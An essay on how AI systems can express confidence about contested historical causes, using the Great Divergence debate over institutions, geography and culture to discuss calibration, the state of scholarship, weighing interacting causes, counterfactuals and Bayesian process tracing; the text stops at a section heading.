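# How AI systems should handle contested questions about the causes of history: confidence, framing and the state of scholarship

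## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Economists and historians have argued since at least the eighteenth century about why some countries are rich and others poor. Montesquieu emphasized climate, and Adam Smith emphasized markets and the rules around them. People now also put the question to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Many of these people will never read the scholarship, so it matters a good deal how confident the answer sounds, which views it includes, and whether it conveys how far specialists are from agreeing. The same difficulty arises with the fall of Rome or the origins of the First World War. The wealth of countries is a convenient main case because economists have measured and debated it in such detail.

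Nobody doubts the income gap between rich and poor countries. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) reports that the richest fifth of countries have around 30 times the income of the poorest fifth, and that the poorest have grown richer without catching up. The academy gave that year's prize to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for their work on institutions, the rules by which a society runs its economy and politics.

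An AI model asked "Why are some countries rich and others poor?" might credit institutions, saying that countries with secure property rights and limits on their rulers prospered and the others did not. Serious scholars hold that view, and the model could cite a Nobel prize in support, but the person who asked would be left believing that the question is settled. Another model might list institutions, geography, culture, colonialism, trade and luck, give each a sentence, and conclude that the question is complex. Nothing in that answer is false, but the reader learns almost nothing from it because the list doesn't show which explanations have strong evidence and which have little.

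Human experts also switch between bold and careful versions of a claim. The academy used the example of Nogales, a city split by the border fence between the United States and Mexico, and concluded that the decisive difference between the richer north and the poorer south was "not geography or culture, but institutions". On the first page of the same document, it called institutions "one important explanation" of differences between countries, so a model could repeat either statement and represent the academy faithfully.

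### The Great Divergence and three explanations of it

Much of the historical argument concerns the Great Divergence, the opening of the income gap between north-western Europe and Asia, mostly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and others have reconstructed incomes for the period from tax rolls, customs accounts, parish registers and similar records. *Accounting for the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2021) compiles estimates that put output per person in 1700 at 1,563 dollars in Britain and 1,030 in China, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. By 1850 the figures were 2,997 and 600. British output per person had gone from about one and a half times China's to five times, as Britain grew richer and China poorer.

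Comparing Britain with the whole of China is a little unfair, though. China had about 160 million people in 1600 and Great Britain about 4 million, so many historians prefer to compare Britain or the Netherlands with the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around the lower Yangzi river. Kenneth Pomeranz, who coined the name "Great Divergence" in 2000, argued that the Delta was level with the richest parts of Europe as late as 1800. Historians in an older tradition thought Europe was pulling ahead by 1500 or even earlier. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, found the Delta broadly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700. They describe an eighteenth-century start as an emerging consensus, which Pomeranz has since endorsed. The journal version, Broadberry and Zhai (2026), keeps that date. The take-off for the world as a whole came later, after 1820,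 according to *The Maddison Project* (2024), which presents long-run income data from GGDC, a research centre at Groningen.

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* distinguishes between proximate and fundamental causes of wealth. Proximate causes are the direct sources of income, such as machinery, schooling and technology. A fundamental cause explains why one country accumulated these and another did not. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) call the question of why some countries are richer than others the "most trite yet crucial question" in their field. An economist might first answer it by listing proximate causes, but they regard that answer as incomplete. They quote the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who wrote that innovation, education and the like "are not causes of growth; they are growth".

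Most of the debate is about three candidates for the fundamental cause:

- **Institutions:** property rights, law and limits on the powerful decide whether ordinary people find it worth their while to invest, learn and invent.
- **Geography:** climate, soil, disease and location make some places more productive than others, whatever rules people adopt.
- **Culture:** the values and beliefs that a society passes down, religious ones among them, affect how people work, save and deal with each other.

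The list is a convenient grouping. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that there is "no conventional wisdom" on what counts as a fundamental explanation, and they consider luck as a fourth candidate but reject it as insufficient. Koyama and Rubin add demography and colonialism in *How the World Became Rich*.

Scholars who use the same headings disagree less about whether each factor played a part than about how large that part was. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that economic institutions are the major source of income differences between countries, although culture and geography "may also matter". Broadberry thinks institutions played an important part in the Great Divergence, but he finds it hard to understand without geography, which for him includes both natural advantages such as coal and acquired ones such as access to large markets. A reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists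 (2024) took the main conclusion of Koyama and Rubin's book to be that no single explanation is enough, but that certain factors are essential.

This makes the prompt a contested question, meaning one that informed specialists answer in incompatible ways after seeing the same evidence. Disagreement among the public, or between specialists and people who have not looked at the evidence, would not be enough. Contested questions also usually have uncontested parts. For example, no specialist in this debate thinks that China was richer than Britain in 1850.

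### What a language model learns from the debate

A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, developers train the model further, often using people's ratings of its replies, until it answers questions helpfully.

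The text used in the first stage of training includes a large share of what people have published, including books, journals, newspapers, encyclopedias, forum arguments and student essays. On why some countries are richer than others, it includes arguments for and against institutions as the cause, popular books that favour geography, a century of commentary on Max Weber's thesis about Protestantism, and many summaries of all these. A model can therefore explain almost any camp's argument well. But the training text doesn't reliably show how widely each view is held, or by whom, because a bestseller and its imitators take up far more of it than a technical reply that seriously weakened the bestseller's argument.

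A reader cannot tell from a model's prose how sure the model ought to be. People write about settled and unsettled matters in much the same declarative sentences, and a model trained on those sentences does the same. The model's internal probabilities do not directly show how sure it ought to be either. After the words "the main reason is", a model may give "institutions" a high probability because many writers have continued that way, whether or not institutions are in fact the main reason. Readers of a scholarly article have some protection because they know who wrote it, and Acemoglu and his co-authors say in their abstract that they are developing a case for institutions. A model's answer has no author whose commitments a reader could look up.

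Some evidence suggests that models need the most scrutiny on contested questions. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 45,983 responses that leading economists had given to 885 propositions in a standing survey, the IGM Economic Experts Panel. The models mostly took the same side as the expert consensus, but they did systematically worse where the experts were divided, and their success depended on how densely the training data covered a topic. Because the panel surveyed economists rather than historians, the result applies to the Great Divergence only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

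### Calibration, and why history makes it hard

How sure a model should be is a question of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often, or how well, the claims are borne out. In the standard example, a weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain is well calibrated at that level if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given that forecast, overconfident if it rains on only half of them, and underconfident if it rains on nine in ten. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of research on how decision-makers use expert opinion, gives a general definition that goes back to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. An expert is well calibrated if, for each probability they state, the events given that probability happen with that frequency in the long run.

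Two things follow from the definition. One day's weather can never show that a 70 per cent forecast was wrong, because the definition concerns a whole collection of forecasts. And calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30 days in a hundred, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every single morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. (The methods for scoring probabilities deal with this, and they come later.)

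Researchers can run this check on language models wherever events eventually settle the question. The calibration plots in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) show that the models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, stated probabilities of up to about 70 per cent were close to how often the events happened, but above that level its accuracy fell sharply. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated when asked for a direct prediction than when asked to give it as a narrative.

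None of this applies easily to the Great Divergence, which happened only once. Nobody can rerun the eighteenth century with British institutions in the Yangzi Delta, or with the coalfields somewhere else, and compare incomes. If a model gives a 70 per cent probability to the claim that institutions were the main cause, no later event will show whether the claim is right. Pooling it with a hundred other claims about historical causes does not help, because we don't have the answers to those either.

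Even the measurements, which are much firmer than the explanations, show the problem. Historians who reconstruct past incomes often use judgement to set the margins of error on their figures. Broadberry grades the Chinese output series under the Ming dynasty as "good", which means a margin of 5 to 15 per cent either way, but admits that the statistical basis for reading such margins as 95 per cent confidence is "somewhat tenuous". Solar, in *China's GDP*, objected that the government spending series behind the Chinese figures was implausible. His revision lowers income per person by up to a third, mainly in the Ming period, and implies that the divergence may date from the sixteenth century unless a peak in Chinese income around 1700 turns out to be real. Broadberry, Guan and Li, in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, replied with corrected data and again dated the start of the divergence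 to around 1700. Their new series stayed inside the margins they had first published, while a cut of a third falls well outside them. Whether the original margins were too narrow depends on who is right about Chinese government spending several centuries ago, and no official figure is going to turn up to settle that. Better data did move opinion on the timing, so evidence can change views a good deal, though slowly and through further argument.

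*Learning from Experts* also describes a different notion of calibration, from the statistician Dennis Lindley, that doesn't depend on outcomes. Lindley defines an expert as calibrated if the person taking the advice would adopt the expert's probability as their own. This definition applies directly to history, but it depends entirely on the judgement of the person taking the advice, and someone who asks a model why some countries are poor is usually asking because they don't have that judgement yet.

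### Confidence in a claim and confidence about the field

A partial solution is to distinguish between two things an answer can be confident about. "Institutions explain most of the income gap between countries" is a claim about the world, while "Most economists who study growth think that institutions explain most of the gap" is a claim about economists. Archives, income series and statistical studies provide evidence on the first claim. We can check the second by asking economists or reading their work.

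The claim about economists concerns the state of scholarship, meaning what specialists accept, reject and dispute on a question at a given date, and how strongly. The definition includes a date because agreement can change. Broadberry and Zhai write that when Pomeranz named the Great Divergence in 2000, there was very little agreement about its timing or its causes. Agreement has since grown a good deal on the timing, but not as much on the causes. A model that relied on text from around 2000 would describe the timing as more disputed than it now is.

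A model can be more confident about what specialists believe than about whether they are right. On the timing, it might be nearly certain that most specialists now favour the eighteenth century, and still give some probability to Solar's earlier date, since majorities of specialists have been wrong before. On the causes, it can be very sure that specialists are divided and quite unsure which of them is correct. "I am not certain" would then be a poor summary, because it leaves out the division among specialists, which the model has every reason to be certain about.

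Wording often blurs the difference between describing the field and judging what caused an event. "Scholars debate this" describes the field without indicating how likely any explanation is to be true. "It was probably institutions" is a judgement about the cause, but a reader can easily mistake it for a report of scholarly consensus. The model that chose institutions as the explanation may have made a defensible, if overconfident, guess about the cause, but it gave a false impression of the field. The model that listed six factors said little about the field and made no judgement about the cause.

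A claim about what specialists believe can be checked now. To test a model's claim that three-quarters of economic historians rank institutions as the most important cause of wealth, a researcher can survey economic historians and compare the numbers. The result will depend on who counts as a specialist and how the question is worded, and it will not show why some countries are rich. But the survey does provide a check on part of the model's confidence, and no such check will ever be available for the causes of the Great Divergence.

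## What it means to say that one cause mattered most

If asked which cause of the wealth of countries mattered most, most economic historians would probably give an answer, but they might not all be answering the same question. "Why are some countries rich and others poor?" doesn't specify which countries, at what date, or compared with what. The word "most" adds a separate problem, because causes that work together often don't each have a definite share of the effect.

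### Three questions in one prompt

Someone who types the prompt may want to know why sustained growth began in Britain rather than in the Netherlands, why it began in Europe rather than in China, or why some former colonies are so much richer than others today. Scholars choose between these readings too. The economic historian Peer Vries opens *Escaping poverty* (Vries, 2013) with almost the same words as the prompt, but within a few lines he is asking how modern growth emerged, which he studies by comparing Britain with China. *Popular information* (2024), the Nobel organisation's general-reader summary of that year's economics prize, answers the broad question by looking at the political and economic systems that European colonisers introduced.

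An explanation can answer one of these questions well and another poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues trace secure property rights and limits on monarchs to the seventeenth century, in England after the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution, and in the Netherlands after the revolt against the Habsburgs. These institutions may help explain why both countries drew ahead of places where rulers could still seize property. But they cannot by themselves explain why Britain industrialised before the Netherlands, because both countries had them. Both were also already rich, and Vries counts them as the wealthiest countries of the pre-industrial world.

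To explain why Britain industrialised before the Netherlands, a historian needs something that Britain had and the Netherlands lacked. Margaret Jacob, a historian of science, looked at how scientific learning spread to people who could use it. Voth's *Culture and the Great Escape* summarises her argument as being that bureaucratic constraints and educational cultures held back the Netherlands, Prussia and France, each for different reasons. Comparing Britain with China suggests other possible causes. In *The origins of the Great Divergence*, a review of Vries's book, the economist Branko Milanovic finds four features in the book's account of Britain: expensive labour alongside cheap energy and money, a workforce that had to live by wages, a large state, and the use of force overseas. On this account, China had the reverse of each. But the Dutch Republic also had high taxes and an overseas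 empire, so part of this list does little to explain why the Dutch did not industrialise first.

The prompt leaves out the outcome to be explained, meaning the exact fact a causal claim is about, including what it is contrasted with. Philosophers like to illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. *Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott, 2008) retells the story and points out that the reply explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than shops, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

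*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives an example closer to the Dutch case. A man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not. Mackie calls the range of cases within which we look for a difference the causal field. When the field is Britain and the Netherlands, property rights cannot explain the difference, because both countries had them.

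The economics prizes of 2024 and 2025 went to work on different contrasts, though they can look like rival answers. The 2024 prize went to work on differences between countries. Half of the 2025 prize went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) described the research as an attempt to explain why growth took off around 1800, why it then continued, and why Britain came first. Two of those three questions compare one period with another. Someone could accept Mokyr's answer to them, which gives a large role to science and technology, and still think that institutions explain most of the gap between rich and poor countries today.

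### Causes, conditions and sets of conditions

Popular arguments about history often treat a cause as either a necessary condition, without which the outcome would not have occurred, or a sufficient condition, which guarantees the outcome. For example, a critic objects that some country had good institutions and stayed poor (so institutions are not sufficient), or that another grew rich under a dictator (so they are not necessary), and concludes that institutions were not the cause.

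Mackie showed why this doesn't follow. In his example, investigators decide that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know it was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know it was not sufficient, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short-circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the outcome occurs if and only if (*A* and *X*) or *Y*, where *A* is the cause, *X* is the other conditions it needed, and *Y* is all the other ways of getting the same result.

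On this account, a historian who says "good institutions caused British growth" is making three claims. Institutions were a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for growth. Britain had the whole set, which might include coal, skilled artisans and foreign markets. No other sufficient set was present there. The historian can have good grounds for saying this without being able to list the rest of the set, just as the investigators can blame the short-circuit without listing everything that had to be true of the house.

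But Mackie's account does not rank the conditions that together produce an effect. The short-circuit and the flammable material were both needed for the fire, and we mention the short-circuit because we take the contents of the house for granted. Mackie concedes that the choice to treat a feature as a possible cause or as background is generally arbitrary. Some of the disagreement over whether coal or institutions "really" caused the Industrial Revolution may reflect which of the two each side takes for granted.

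### A worked case

An invented example shows what happens when someone tries to rank causes anyway. Suppose income depends on only two things, each of which is either good or bad.

| | Bad geography | Good geography |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad institutions** | 1 | 2 |
| **Good institutions** | 2 | 8 |

A country with both advantages has an income of 8 and a country with neither has 1, so the gain is 7. If we add good institutions first, income rises from 1 to 2, and institutions account for one-seventh of the gain. Adding good geography then raises income from 2 to 8, and geography accounts for six-sevenths. If we add geography first, the shares swap. The table gives no reason to prefer either order. We might be able to find out which advantage a country acquired first, but that wouldn't help much, because acquiring an advantage earlier doesn't make it less important.

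One option is to average over the two orders, which gives each cause 3.5, or exactly half. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. It has attractive properties for dividing a profit among partners, but as a statement about history it is only a convention. Crediting 1 to institutions, 1 to geography and the remaining 5 to the combination would be just as reasonable. The shares also depend on the scale, even when the incomes stay the same. Economists often compare incomes by ratios, and going from 1 to 8 is three doublings. Institutions account for one doubling if added first and two if added second, so their share now ranges from one-third to two-thirds instead of from one-seventh to six-sevenths.

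In the table, institutions also explain more about why the rich country is rich than about why the poor country is poor. If the rich country lost its good institutions, its income would fall from 8 to 2. If the poor country gained them, its income would rise only from 1 to 2. Someone studying the rich country and someone studying the poor one would therefore disagree about how much institutions matter, and both would be right. The comparison of Britain with China may be similar. If Britain needed all four of the features that Milanovic lists and China had none, taking any one away from Britain would have made a great difference, while giving any one to China would have made little.

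### What philosophers say about weighing causes

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in a 1974 article, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, that where causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. In his example, if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

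Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) uses a similar pair of cases, a particle that several forces push at once and a corn plant that grows from its genes and its environment. Each force on the particle has its own size, and the forces add up to the total, so it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed. The height of a single plant can't be divided this way into a part due to genes and a part due to environment.

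Scientists often respond by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a field goes with variation in fertiliser, instead of how much of one plant's height is due to fertiliser. Analysis of variance, the statistical method for this, does produce percentages. Lewontin objects that they describe one population at one time. If every country in the invented example had good institutions, institutions would explain none of the variation in income, yet losing them would still cut the richest countries' incomes by three-quarters.

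Lewontin also shows that removing the variation in a cause need not reduce inequality by that cause's share of the variance. Suppose there are four countries, one from each cell of the table. The variance of their incomes, a standard measure of spread, is about 7.7. If all four had good institutions, two would have an income of 2 and two an income of 8, and the variance would rise to 9.

Northcott is more hopeful about weighing causes. The strength of a cause, on his definition, is the level of the outcome with the cause minus the level with a stated alternative, while everything else stays as it actually was:

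strength of *C* = *E*(*C*₁ and *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ and *W*)

Here *C*₁ is the cause as it actually was, *C*₀ is the alternative, *W* is the background conditions and *E* is the resulting level of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, *E* is its probability. Northcott illustrates the definition with the Nazi rise to power, using made-up figures. In the example, mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. The probability would have been 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the anti-Semitism. The strengths of the three causes are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so unemployment mattered most in this example. The order in which the causes are considered doesn't matter, because the calculation removes each one from the actual situation and puts it back before removing the next.

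The three strengths add up to 1.8, more than the whole probability. Northcott regards this as the normal result when causes reinforce each other, and it means that several causes can each be responsible for most of an outcome. In the invented example, institutions and geography each have a strength of 6 in the rich country, out of a gain of 7. Each therefore accounts for most of the gain, and two scholars could argue for years over which one does, even though both claims are true.

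I think Lewontin and Northcott disagree less than they seem to.

Lewontin denies that interacting causes have shares that add up to the whole, and the strengths Northcott defines don't add up to it. Northcott also admits that the alternative *C*₀ depends on what the person asking cares about, but argues that once the alternative and the outcome are fixed, the strength is objective. But estimating that strength in the British case would require knowing how incomes would have developed with weaker property rights and everything else unchanged, and Northcott grants that such estimates are especially hard in history.

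### When a percentage means something

A percentage share has a clear meaning when the effects simply add. If the invented incomes were 1, 3, 4 and 6, good institutions would add 2 whatever the geography, and good geography would add 3 whatever the institutions. Institutions would then account for 40 per cent of the gain, whichever advantage came first. Shares are also clear when the effects multiply. If each advantage doubles income regardless of the other, each accounts for one of the two doublings.

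Lewontin complains that researchers tend to assume that effects add instead of testing whether they do. A common defence is that the interaction was small in the data. Lewontin replies that data from a narrow range of conditions will usually understate the interaction. For instance, a sample of countries that nearly all have poor geography would provide little evidence about the effect of institutions where geography is good.

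Variance shares are also meaningful, provided that whoever reports them names the population and the date and doesn't present them as the causes of any one country's wealth. Lewontin sees little use for them, but the philosopher Neven Sesardic defended their use in genetics. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that the two sides have different concepts of causation and different purposes.

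An average effect over many cases is a different quantity again. In the invented example, good institutions raise income by 1 where geography is bad and by 6 where it is good. If nine countries in ten have bad geography, the average effect is 1.5, and if nine in ten have good geography, it is 5.5, though income doesn't rise by either amount in any country. An economist who compares dozens of former colonies can estimate an average of this kind, but can't tell from it what institutions did in Britain. The British case allows no average because, as Voth notes, going first happens only once, which limits how far statistics can decide between explanations of it.

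### Causes that produce other causes

So far the example has treated institutions and geography as separate causes. In the actual debate, each candidate cause helps to produce the others, so the distinction between proximate causes (the direct sources of income) and fundamental causes matters.

Scholars disagree about which causes are fundamental. Acemoglu and colleagues treat geography as a candidate for the fundamental cause. According to Milanovic's review, Vries classes geography as a direct cause, trade and innovation as proximate causes, and institutions, the state and culture as the deepest causes.

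Northcott argues, against a common assumption, that a deeper cause is not necessarily more important, using an example adapted from Sober, Erik Olin Wright and Andrew Levine. A government could choose among 30 policies, 5 of them radical, but the threat that investors will withdraw their money rules out the radical ones, and a minister then picks one of the remaining 25. The threat explains why the country got a conventional policy rather than a radical one, while the minister's choice explains why it got this conventional policy rather than another. Which cause is more important depends on which of these facts needs explaining.

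Northcott finds the same mistake in an argument about Rome. The historian A. H. M. Jones gave the barbarian invasions priority over internal decay because the invasions had partly caused the decay, but an earlier cause is not necessarily a stronger one.

The institutional account of England includes a chain of this kind. Acemoglu and colleagues say explicitly that institutions have causes of their own. In their account, Atlantic trade enriched English merchants, who together with the landed gentry could then field forces strong enough to defeat the king, and the settlement that followed strengthened property rights. A country needs access to the Atlantic to profit from Atlantic trade, so geography is part of the explanation from the start.

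Suppose, to simplify, that an Atlantic coast helped growth only through these political changes. Growth would then have required both the coast and checks on the king's power. "Geography did it" and "institutions did it" would describe two steps in the same causal chain, so evidence for one would not count against the other.

Culture makes the causal chain harder to follow, since it may shape institutions and geography may shape it. Cultural traits also tend to occur together. Voth points out that almost no historical society had strong nuclear families without also being individualistic, so nobody can observe the effect of one without the other. How quickly a cause works matters too. Northcott imagines a country where middle-class wealth produces a belief in political rights, and that belief produces democratic reform. A change in belief alone might bring reform soon but then fade, while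 a change in wealth would take longer to work but last. Belief would therefore explain more about the next few years, and wealth more about the long run.

Much of the disagreement over institutions, geography and culture remains after this, but as narrower questions. Does geography affect income today other than through institutions, for example through disease or poor soil? Could a country with unfavorable geography still acquire good institutions, and would they make it rich? When culture and institutions both change, which usually changes first? These questions have answers, at least in principle. Someone could believe that geography shaped institutions centuries ago and still think that reforming institutions is the best hope for a poor country now.

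### Identifying the question before stating a confidence

Specialists therefore disagree partly about which question to ask. One scholar may credit institutions for the gap between former colonies, while another credits scientific culture for Britain's lead over the Netherlands. These claims answer different questions and do not contradict each other, so it is wrong for a model to present them as two sides of one debate.

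Other disagreements remain even when everyone agrees on the question. Milanovic reports that Vries gives China a "nil" chance of starting an industrial revolution, whereas Pomeranz and like-minded historians thought its chances around 1750 were as good as western Europe's. Both sides are discussing the same countries, period and outcome, so they cannot both be right.

A model should therefore decide what it is explaining before it says how sure it is. In answer to the standing prompt, it could say that it takes the question to be about income differences between countries today, give its view of their causes, and add that the question of why growth began in Britain may have a different answer. It could also replace "mattered most" with a definite quantity, such as how much poorer a rich country would be with worse institutions and the same geography. If it only reports 60 per cent confidence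 that institutions mattered most, part of the remaining 40 per cent may be doubt about what happened, which better evidence could reduce, and the rest may come from not having settled what "most" means, which more evidence about the eighteenth century would not resolve.

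## How historians and economists justify causal claims

After choosing which question to answer, a scholar still has to show that a suggested cause made a difference. Historians and economists learn to do this in different ways, and each group considers some of the other's habits careless. A language model learns the phrases of both, but a phrase like "led to" doesn't show which standard of proof the original writer had in mind.

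### What historians ask of an explanation

Historians rarely accept a single cause. In *What Is History* (1961), E. H. Carr imagined exam candidates explaining why revolution broke out in Russia in 1917. A candidate who gave only one cause would be lucky to get a third-class mark. One who listed a dozen might get a second, with the comment "well-informed, but unimaginative". To get a first, a candidate would have to put the causes in some order and explain how they relate to each other. By that standard, a model that lists six reasons for the wealth of countries and then calls the question complex would not earn a first, because it hasn't ordered the reasons or explained how they relate.

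Chris Campbell, a doctoral student in British history, got a weaker answer than that after asking ChatGPT what caused the British Empire's growth. Campbell describes the exchange in *Back to Basics*, a blog post for the North American Conference on British Studies. ChatGPT gave a "clear breakdown" into mercantilism, geopolitical rivalry and the civilising mission, but it included no caveats and did not mention the slave trade. This was one exchange, so it proves little about models in general.

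The French medievalist Marc Bloch, in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, called belief in the single cause a superstition and suspected it was often a disguised search for someone to blame. Unlike a judge, who asks whose fault an event was, a scholar asks why it happened and accepts that the answer may not be simple. Jacques Barzun, in a passage quoted in IWP Books' *A Single Cause* (2020), argued that researchers can isolate one condition and match it to one effect only in a laboratory.

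Before Mackie, Bloch argued that the line between causes and background conditions is partly arbitrary. He used an example from the economist François Simiand, in which a doctor says that a microbe caused an epidemic and that poverty was a condition, while a sociologist says the reverse.

Bloch's last point was that historians have to look for causes rather than assume them. Some geographers had assumed that scarce water makes country people live close together and that plentiful water lets them spread out. Bloch pointed to places where people crowded together for safety although every plot had its own spring, and to parts of Sardinia where they lived scattered and walked a long way to the well. Water might still have determined how people settled in some places, but someone had to prove it.

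David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) catalogues errors in historical reasoning. A customer review on Desertcart mentions two that concern causes: assuming that one event caused another because it came first, and listing many causes without sorting them. Fischer also criticizes the use of the "rise of the middle class" as an explanation. Historians have found it in every period from the twelfth century to the twentieth and used it to explain the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution and fascism, among many other things. If the middle class was always rising, its rise cannot explain why growth took off in the eighteenth century.

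Some of these habits have become professional rules. Under the American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023), historians should not omit evidence against their own interpretation, and should make students aware of "multiple causes and varying interpretations". The statement's sentence "Multiple, conflicting perspectives are among the truths of history" mostly concerns the people historians study, who saw their own world differently from one another and often fought over it. It could be misread as an instruction to give every theory equal space, but the association explicitly denies that all interpretations are equally valid. Historians who address the public may give their own view, as long as they show how the evidence supports it.

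### Testing a claim by imagining it away

In a 1905 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the sociologist Max Weber described how historians pick out the causes that mattered. They imagine changing one condition while keeping the others the same, and ask what general experience would lead them to expect. Weber took an example from the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought the battle of Marathon had helped decide whether Greece would develop its own free culture or a priestly one under Persian protection. To defend this claim, a historian needs facts about the situation, such as the Persians' use of local religions to control their subjects elsewhere, and general knowledge of how people tend to behave.

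Weber argued that Meyer could not claim a Persian victory at Marathon *must* have changed Greek culture, only that a change was to be expected. He compared this with a loaded die, which favours one face without guaranteeing it. We can measure a die's bias by throwing it many times, but Marathon happened only once. Weber therefore thought historians could judge that circumstances favoured an outcome more or less strongly, but could not put a number on it.

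The same test can show that an event hardly mattered. Two shots were fired in Berlin just before the revolution of March 1848, but Meyer believed that almost any incident would have set it off. Weber agreed that, if so, the shots were unimportant. But if someone could show that the revolution would very probably not have happened without them, historians would have to attribute it to the shots, even if they were an accident.

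Carr dismissed this as a "parlour game". He observed that people speculate about how the Russian Revolution might have been avoided because they dislike its results, and that nobody does the same with the Norman Conquest. He may be right about their motives, but historians still need some way of telling important causes from unimportant ones. Carr proposed to keep the causes that could apply to other cases. Suppose a drunk driver in a car with bad brakes kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Carr would keep the drink and the brakes, because drunk driving and bad brakes will kill other people, and drop Robinson's smoking. The historian Richard Evans objects, in the Institute of Historical Research's *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr*, that many real causes have no lesson for present policy. A historian who followed Carr's rule would also have to leave luck out of the explanation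 of the Industrial Revolution, even if Britain went first partly by luck.

A historical counterfactual is usually acceptable if the imagined change is small, fits what we know about the period, and can be traced step by step to the different outcome. The claim that slavery and cotton production were essential to the rise of the industrial economy is a good test of these criteria. *The New History of Capitalism and the Methodologies of Economic History* (Geloso and Glock, 2022) attributes this claim to several recent historians of capitalism.

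Removing slavery from the whole Atlantic world after 1500 is far too large a counterfactual to assess, because it would also alter the colonies, the sugar trade and several wars. A smaller one is to suppose that the American Congress had banned slavery in its western territories from 1800 onwards, and that the ban had held. Congress came within one vote of passing this ban in 1784, and the territories were to include land that later grew a great deal of cotton.

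British mills were already spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s, when their supplies came mostly from the Caribbean and the Ottoman Empire, so the ban would have come too late to prevent the start of mechanisation. Free workers could also grow cotton, as they did on a large scale in the American South after 1865. But they might have been slower to settle the new land, or have demanded more pay. Raw cotton would then have cost more, and the British industry would have grown more slowly. These steps are plausible, and they support the claim that American slavery contributed to the industry's growth, but not that it was essential, because none of them would have stopped Britain from industrialising. Since much of the earlier Caribbean cotton was also slave-grown, testing the importance of slavery as a whole would require imagining a larger change to history, and the answer would be less certain.

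### Process tracing, with numbers

Historians also examine a single case for evidence they would expect to find if one explanation were true but not if its rival were. Political scientists call this process tracing. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the development research institute IIED, the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but it cannot estimate a net effect.

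Take an invented mill owner who bought spinning machines in 1790. On one hypothesis the owner wanted to save on wages, and would not have bought the machines if labour had been cheap. On the other, the owner would have bought them anyway, because they made better yarn. A historian starts out thinking these equally likely, and then finds a letter in which the owner works out how much the machines will save in wages. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of finding such a letter if the first hypothesis is true and a 10 per cent chance if the second is, since even an owner who cared mainly about quality might have done the sum. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

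new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ chance under the second)

Even odds multiplied by 40 ÷ 10 become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. A historian who began by thinking the second hypothesis nine times as likely as the first would end up at 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent, after reading the same letter.

Now suppose the historian finds an 1850 newspaper article that also reports that the owner wanted to save on wages. If the article were independent of the letter and equally strong evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the journalist got the story from the letter, then once we know about the letter, the article is just as likely to exist under either hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent. If the journalist had also spoken to an old foreman, the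 article might multiply the odds by perhaps 1.5, making them 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

Counting copies as separate evidence quickly inflates the odds. Treating the letter and four copies of it as five independent pieces of evidence would give odds of 1,024 to 1. Language models are vulnerable to this error because bestsellers and their imitators make up so much of their training text.

The hypotheses must also be mutually exclusive. "High wages mattered" and "coal mattered" can both be true, so the two hypotheses about the mill owner specify what the owner would have done if labour had been cheap.

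The 40 and 10 per cent are made up, and real historians would struggle to produce much better figures. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, grant that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. They still recommend writing them down in some cases, partly because it helps to show exactly where scholars disagree. Two historians might find that they disagree only about how often a quality-minded owner would have written such a letter, and they would then know to read other owners' letters.

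### Why economists distrust correlations

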